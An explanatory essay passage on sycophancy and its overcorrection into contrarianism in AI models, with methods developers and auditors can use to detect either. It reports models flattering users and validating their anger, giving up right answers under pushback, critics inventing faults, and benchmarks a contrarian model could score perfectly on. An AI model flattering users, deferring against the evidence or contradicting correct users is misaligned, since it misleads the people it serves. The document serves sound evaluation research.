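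The trained model can't have always disagreed with users, or it would have scored 100 percent. It may still have learned a bias toward disagreeing with them. The truth serum doesn't directly reward this bias, because the score doesn't refer to the user's opinion. The risk is greater when the developer rewards right answers, as in the last row of the table of rewards. If every user in the training data is wrong, the model gets the full reward for opposing them.

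A model trained only on examples where the user is wrong can score well by always disagreeing. A developer can remove this shortcut by adding examples where the user is right. With equal numbers of each, a model that always disagrees would score 50 percent. The developer should also report accuracy separately for the two groups, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

### Confident disagreement with a weaker supervisor

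Sometimes the people training a model know less than it does, and the labels they supply contain mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, imitates this by using a small model to supervise a large one. The small model learns a task from correct answers, then labels new examples, and the large model trains on those labels, errors included.

The study measures how much of the gap between the two models this training closes. For example, if the weak supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 90 percent of the time when trained on correct labels but is right 75 percent of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels, the training has closed half of the gap. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), still uses this measure.

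To stop the strong model from copying its supervisor's errors, the researchers added a term that rewards it for confidence in its own predictions. Let w be the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and let s be the strong model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Training then moves the strong model toward the target

(1 − α) × w + α × s,

where α is the weight on its own view. The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the rest. The strong model therefore begins by learning the task from its supervisor.

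Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of yes at 80 percent and the strong model puts it at 10 percent. Ordinary training pulls the strong model toward 80. With α at 0.75, the target gives 75 percent of the weight to the strong model's own view, rounded to zero, and the rest to the supervisor's. The target is then 20 percent, which keeps most of the strong model's disagreement. If the strong model had put the chance at 90 percent, its view would have rounded to 100 and the target would have been 95. The term therefore strengthens agreement as well as disagreement, so it doesn't reward opposition for its own sake, but it also strengthens the model's mistakes.

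A model could satisfy this term by confidently giving the same answer to everything. The balance correction counters this by setting the rounding cutoff so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as yes. If four examples have probabilities of yes of 55, 60, 70 and 90 percent, a fixed cutoff of 50 percent would count all four as yes, while the adjusted cutoff counts only the top two.

This correction sets an exact quota, which makes sense because the researchers had balanced their data so that about half the right answers were yes. With other data, a developer would have to estimate that share from the supervisor's labels. The correction made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

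On 22 language tasks, the confidence term raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest model. It slightly hurt the performance of smaller strong models. Agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong, which distinguishes useful disagreement from contrarianism.

These results may not apply to human supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that future models may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a weaker AI's errors. The tested models had also learned from human writing, so they may have already encountered much of the knowledge the experiment tried to bring out.

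*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a mathematical account in which a strong model's improvement depends on how much it still disagrees with its supervisor after training on the supervisor's labels. The theory covers numerical predictions, though the paper suggests that something similar holds for yes-or-no answers. This doesn't mean a developer should reward disagreement directly, because a contrarian model would also disagree a great deal without being any more accurate.

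*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence term on small GPT-2 models and found that it helped only slightly. The researchers gave the term a weight of 0.2 because they trained on small batches and worried that it would make training unstable. The large gains of 2023 may therefore depend on a wide gap between the models and a heavy weight on the stronger model's own predictions.

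### Critics that invent faults

Developers also train models to criticise other models' work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated several critiques of it. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF, as developers do for chat assistants.

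CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints than the contractors did, even though raters were told to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial claim.

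The method for choosing a final critique had a similar effect to paying critics per finding. It prompted the model to add comments, then picked the version with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of comments.

If the bonus is 0.2, a doubtful comment that lowers the score by 0.1 is still included. A larger bonus therefore catches more real bugs but also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training other models, and they describe the rate of false alarms and nitpicks as "still quite high".

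The training examples may have contributed, because most contained a planted bug. The researchers included some unmodified code, but raters agreed less about critiques of it, and critics trained on it alone did much worse. Still, a critic that rarely sees sound work has little chance to learn when to approve it.

In another experiment, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24 percent of cases. A second person without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT's reports were therefore informative, but about three quarters of them didn't reveal a serious problem. Seeing the critiques may also have made some reviewers harsher.

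Contractors who worked with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims, often by deleting its comments. A person can therefore decide which of a model's criticisms to keep, though this gets harder as the work under review gets more difficult.

AI critics have improved greatly since then. Few of the reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl were false alarms, though most overstated how serious the bug was. A developer could design the reward to discourage both faults. The critic would gain reward if a revision based on its comments passed tests that the original code had failed, and lose reward if the revision broke working code. To keep the critic from overstating a bug, the developer could also score its severity rating against an arbiter's.

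### Did ChatGPT start contradicting correct users?

In 2026 some users complained that ChatGPT had gone from flattering people to arguing with them. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT's New Pushback Habit Looks Like an Overcorrection on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT sometimes disputed correct statements, with phrases such as "to push back on what you said slightly". The article refers to widespread user reports but has no named author, identifies none of the users and presents no test. Another article, which appears to be from the same site, describes the complaints as about tone rather than factual accuracy.

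In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model update that it acknowledged was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that its usual evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

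According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness and decided that the problem would block future launches. That is sensible, but testing only for agreeableness gives developers a reason to err in the other direction. A company would also need to block a model that too often contradicts users who are right.

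OpenAI hasn't confirmed that this happened, and AI Productivity noted that the company had not commented on the new habit as of April 2026. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT with more accurate answers and "a more natural conversational tone". The new model might have addressed some of the complaints, but a company could describe almost any update this way.

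The experiments by Ma and colleagues make an overcorrection plausible, but they used much smaller models and can't show what happened to ChatGPT. The complaints are weak evidence because even a good model would provoke some. If 80 of 100 user claims are correct and a model wrongly disputes 10 percent of those, it disputes 8 correct claims. At that rate, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would make a huge number of complaints even if the model hadn't changed. People who had read about sycophancy might also be quicker to notice when ChatGPT disagreed with them. To establish that it overcorrected, someone would have to give the same correct claims to the models from before and after the change and compare how often each disputed them.

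## Testing for reflexive contrarianism

An auditor can't tell from a count of disagreements whether an employee or an AI model is contrarian. Suppose Clara and Dan review the same 100 decisions, 20 of which are wrong, and each objects 25 times. Clara objects to 15 of the wrong decisions and 10 of the right ones, while Dan objects to 5 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Both would meet the same quota, but only Clara's objections help the supervisor tell which decisions are wrong.

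### Hits and false alarms

As with planted faults, the important measure is the gap between the share of wrong decisions that a subordinate objects to (the hit rate) and the share of right decisions they object to (the false-alarm rate).

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 15 of 20, or 75% | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | 62.5 points |
| Dan | 5 of 20, or 25% | 20 of 80, or 25% | 0 |

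To calculate these rates, the auditor has to check all 100 decisions, including those that drew no objection.

Clara and Dan are so different that a fairly short record can separate them. Suppose the auditor calls anyone with a difference above 31 points, about halfway between the two, a good judge. If Clara and Dan keep reviewing at the same underlying rates, the auditor will make mistakes this often:

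| Decisions reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Dan passes by luck | Clara fails by bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 8% | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 20 | under 1% | under 1% |

Modest skill is much harder to detect. A subordinate who objects to 35 percent of wrong decisions and 22.5 percent of right ones also objects 25 times in 100, but the two rates differ by only 12.5 points. A difference of that size would be twice the typical chance variation only after about 350 decisions.

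Most of the uncertainty comes from the wrong decisions, because there are so few. An auditor who can choose old cases from the files should therefore include more wrong decisions. For someone like Dan, 50 wrong and 50 right decisions give about as much information as 156 decisions in the usual proportions.

If the difference is zero, the objections are uninformative, but Dan may be opposing the supervisor on purpose or just guessing. A knowledgeable person can also be contrarian. Someone who objects to 95 percent of wrong decisions and 45 percent of right ones has a good difference of 50 points, yet objects to 55 decisions out of 100. They may have good reason to be cautious, or they may enjoy contradicting the supervisor.

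### Checking confidence

If subordinates record how confident they are, the auditor can also check whether objections made with 70 percent confidence prove right 70 percent of the time. Suppose Clara and Dan each make 25 objections, all with 70 percent confidence. Each should then be right about 17.5 times, and chance typically moves that number by a little over 2. Clara's 15 correct objections are consistent with her stated confidence, but Dan's 5 are too few to be consistent with his.

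Smaller exaggerations take longer to find. If someone claims 70 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time, the auditor needs more than 80 objections before the shortfall is twice the typical chance variation.

The auditor should check calibration separately for objections and agreements. Suppose a subordinate makes 50 objections and 50 agreements, each with 70 percent confidence, and is right in 25 of the objections and 45 of the agreements. They are overconfident when they object and underconfident when they agree, but a combined check would show perfect calibration because they are right 70 percent of the time overall.

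Good calibration isn't enough, either. If Dan claimed only 20 percent confidence in each objection, he would be perfectly calibrated but tell the supervisor nothing beyond the base rate.

### Reversing the supervisor's view

The most direct test for contrarianism is to keep the evidence the same, reverse the supervisor's stated view, and see whether the subordinate's answer changes. The table shows how often four kinds of subordinate might call a plan sound.

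| Subordinate | Supervisor supports the plan | Supervisor opposes it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the supervisor | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Gives the supervisor some weight | 75% | 65% | +10 points |
| Deferential | 90% | 50% | +40 points |
| Contrarian | 50% | 90% | −40 points |

A small positive shift may be sensible if the supervisor knows something about the plan. A negative shift is much harder to justify, except in the rare case where the two people share a large error.

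A person can't judge the same plan twice without remembering it, so a firm would have to show each version to a different, randomly chosen group. With 50 people in each group, chance typically moves the shift by about 9 points, so a contrarian group like the one in the table would still be detectable. To test one individual, the firm could use many different plans and attach a supervisor's supportive view to a random half. It can do this without lying about what supervisors think by finding plans on which two supervisors disagree and showing the subordinate one of their opinions.

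An AI model doesn't normally remember other conversations, so a developer can give it both versions. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, turned this check into a graded measure. For each of 349 claims, they wrote up to 32 prompts ranging from sceptical to convinced, and removed any that contained new evidence. Other AI models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each answer supported the claim. The score is 100 times the slope of the answer's support on the prompt's, with both measured in log odds.

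Suppose a user's apparent belief rises from 20 to 80 percent and the model would otherwise be undecided. With a score of 28, the model's expressed belief rises from about 40 to 60 percent. With a score of −28, it falls from about 60 to 40 percent, which Botas and colleagues call "counter-deference".

In ordinary conversation, the scores of eight leading models tested in August 2026 ranged from +1 for Claude Fable 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, to +28 for GLM-5.2. On this evidence, none was contrarian overall. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to between +17 and +70. A developer who measured only conversations would therefore underestimate how much these models defer.

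A model that defers to users about health and contradicts them about politics might have an average slope of zero, so a developer looking for contrarianism should also examine the slope for each topic. Botas and colleagues also point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well, because its answers would not move with the user's opinion or with good evidence.

### Presenting both sides of a claim

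*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used a simpler version of the reversal check. For each of 25 topics, a user stated a position in one conversation and the opposite position in another, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether it agreed with each.

The model agreed 90 percent of the time when the user said books are better than films, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred films, so its agreement reflected a stable preference for books rather than flattery. On seven other topics, such as cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took an average of 93 percent of the time.

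Buchan then steered the model to reduce this sycophancy, adding the difference between its average activity just before it disagrees and just before it agrees. This cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89 percent. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent, although the model had agreed with them about as often to begin with. (Another calculation in the paper puts that loss at 20 percent.)

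A test that used only false statements about such facts would have missed the damage, because the model already agreed with fewer than 6 percent of them and this didn't change. Only the true statements showed that the method made the model more inclined to disagree in general.

The side effect was larger under a neutral prompt. In the main experiment, Buchan asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. When he used a neutral prompt and half the strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100 to 70 percent, compared with a drop of 3 percent under the casual prompt at the same strength. The neutral prompt alone, without any change to the model's internal activity, reduced the original sycophancy from 93 to 5 percent.

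This is a case study of one small model and one simple method. The method hardly worked on a second model, Mistral-7B, so Buchan could not test the side effect there. But the test takes few resources, and a developer could apply it to any method of reducing sycophancy.

Both-sides testing can also reveal deference on questions that have no answer key. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, describes moral conflicts to AI models from each party's point of view and finds that the models tend to affirm whichever side the user takes. A contrarian model would tell each party that the other was right.

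When a question has a right answer, the developer should count mistaken disagreement as a separate result. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who correctly believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and a model that replies 5. If the model answers 6 when nobody states an opinion, then the user's stated belief caused the error.

### Following users and following good sources

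A model may resist users because it evaluates their claims accurately or because it seldom changes its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this with difficult multiple-choice questions. They added a claim that contradicted the model's answer and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. In half the cases the model's answer was right and the claim was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

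| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 resisted the user's claims, but it also resisted nearly three quarters of the claims from credible sources, and its answers depended less on who made the claim. A test that included only the user's claims would make Opus 5 look far better.

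Which model is more useful depends on how often each kind of claim is right. Suppose that, when a model and someone else disagree, one of them is always right, and that a credible source is right 80 percent of the time but a user only 20 percent. If the rates in the table stayed the same whether or not the claim was true, the models would end up with the right answer this often:

| Model | Credible source disagrees | User disagrees |
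|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 33% |

If half of the disagreements came from mistaken users, Sonnet 5 would be right 56 percent of the time and Opus 5 would be right 52 percent. If nearly all of them did, Opus 5 would be much better.

Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a change of mind by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. A model can't know in advance that a normally reliable textbook contains a misprint. This is reasonable, but a capable model might also have good reason to trust its own calculation over an answer that a source states without support, so the low rates for Opus 5 might partly reflect justified confidence.

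To rule out differences in confidence between models, the researchers also compared each model with itself. Prompts that warned a model against deferring to users, without mentioning other sources, lowered both rates, and the two drops were closely correlated. In each of two open models, the researchers also set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. This made the models less sycophantic but also less likely to accept corrections from credible sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. These results agree with the training trade-offs that Ma and colleagues found.

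None of this shows that Opus 5 is contrarian. Every claim in the comparison opposed the model's own answer, so a model that stuck to its answer would have behaved the same way as one that opposed the user. To tell them apart, a developer would have to include users who state the answer the model would have given anyway. Of the two, only the contrarian model would then change its answer.

### When a challenge raises accuracy

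Asking "Are you sure?" can make a model give up a right answer or help it find a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in four small open models. After each model answered a multiple-choice question, the user expressed doubt without giving a reason. The model then wrote a reply and answered the question again.

Let a be the share of questions the model gets right at first, k the share of right answers it gives up, and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

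(1 − a) × c − a × k,

which is positive when

a < c / (c + k).

For example, Qwen3-4B answered 660 of 1,000 general exam questions correctly. After the challenge, it gave up 13.6 percent of these correct answers, or about 90, and corrected 43.2 percent of the other 340, or about 147. The net gain of about 57 right answers raised its accuracy from 66 to about 72 percent. At these rates, the break-even point is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76 percent, so the challenge would reduce accuracy on any test where the model began above that level.

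The result depended on how much the model could write before its second answer. Lee limited the length of replies in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right at first | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even point | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general exams | 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 points |
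| Qwen3-4B, general exams | 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 points |

Both declines in the table are small enough to be chance, while both gains are statistically significant.

With short replies, the model rarely had room to work through the problem again, so most of its self-correction disappeared. Across four comparisons, allowing longer replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points but changed how often the model gave up right answers by at most 5 points. A test with short replies would therefore make pushback look more harmful than it is.

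Forcing an immediate answer can also hide sycophancy. OLMo-2 7B never changed its answer when Lee made it respond without writing anything first. When it could write a full reply to the general exam questions, it gave up about 20 percent of its right answers and corrected about 34 percent of its wrong ones.

The break-even rule is arithmetic, so it applies to people too. The good judge in the running example is right about 86 percent of the time. If a second look corrected 40 percent of the judge's mistakes but made 5 percent of the right answers wrong, the break-even point would be 89 percent, and the second look would raise accuracy by about 1 point. If it made 10 percent of the right answers wrong, it would lower accuracy. The rates may be quite different for people and for larger models, since Lee tested only one form of challenge, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

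### Benchmarks that reward bad habits

Some well-known tests of sycophancy would give a contrarian model an excellent score. For example, *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) gives models 501 statements from mathematics competitions to prove, all of them altered to be false. GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement 29 percent of the time, the best result among the 11 models. A model that called every statement false would get a perfect score of zero.

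Petrov and colleagues partly guard against this by also testing the models on the original problems. GPT-5 solved 58 percent of them. A model that rejected every statement would fail any original that asked it to prove something true. But 183 of the originals ask for an answer instead of asserting one, so they contain no statement for such a model to reject. A better control would give the model the right answer to each of these problems and ask it to prove that answer.

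Counting how often a model changes its position creates a different problem, because it can reward contrarianism. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) assigns a model one side of a debate and has the user disagree four times in a row. The model scores better the longer it holds its position and the fewer times it reverses it. Holding the assigned position always means opposing the user, so a contrarian would score perfectly, as would a model that repeated its first answer word for word. This scoring is defensible in the debate because the user never offers a counterargument, but it can't show whether the model would accept a good one.

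Even a test that includes both sound and faulty work may not show why a model made a mistake. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to check engineering students' solutions. When a student asked whether the work was correct, the models caught 90 to 100 percent of the planted errors. But when a student insisted that a correct solution was wrong, the models rejected between 1.6 and 50 percent of the solutions to problems the models had solved themselves.

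A model that rejects correct work when a student doubts it may be deferring to the student, or it may find fault with everything. Apostolakis and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone can't separate the two, and they didn't test correct work with a neutral question. A developer could add that question, along with a student who is confident that the work is right. A deferential model would reject the work only when the student doubts it, a habitual fault-finder would reject it in all three cases, and a contrarian would be most likely to reject it when the student is confident.

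Another problem with combining different kinds of changes into one rate is that the result depends on how many questions the model first got right. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined the SycEval benchmark. In one of their tests, the small model Qwen2.5-3B adopted the user's wrong answer on 43.5 percent of the questions it had got right, and the user's right answer on 77.8 percent of those it had got wrong. If it had got 80 percent of the questions right, its overall rate of following the user would be about 50 percent. If it had got only 20 percent right, the rate would be about 71 percent, although its behaviour would be the same.

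The wording of the challenge also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that naming a specific answer, rather than only saying the model was wrong, made models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. SycEval named an answer in some conditions but not in others, and attributed the resulting difference to timing. When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both sets of conditions, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. An auditor should therefore use several wordings, and use the same ones in every condition.

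*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) measures whether models accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones, and finds that a model willing to change its answer isn't necessarily selective. Suppose one model accepts 90 percent of correct suggestions and 80 percent of wrong ones, while another accepts 60 percent and 10 percent. The first accepts more corrections, but the second is much better at distinguishing good advice from bad, because its two acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points rather than 10. This is the same comparison as between Clara's hits and false alarms.

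A developer can catch a model's main bad habits by recording its blind judgment and then testing the model in three situations. The table shows whether each kind of model would do the right thing.

| Model | Keeps a right answer when the user disagrees without a reason | Corrects a wrong answer when the user gives good evidence | Keeps a right answer when the user agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
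| Always agrees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never changes its answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always opposes the user | Yes | No | No |

The third situation is easy to add because the developer can reuse the questions from the first and have the user state the right answer.
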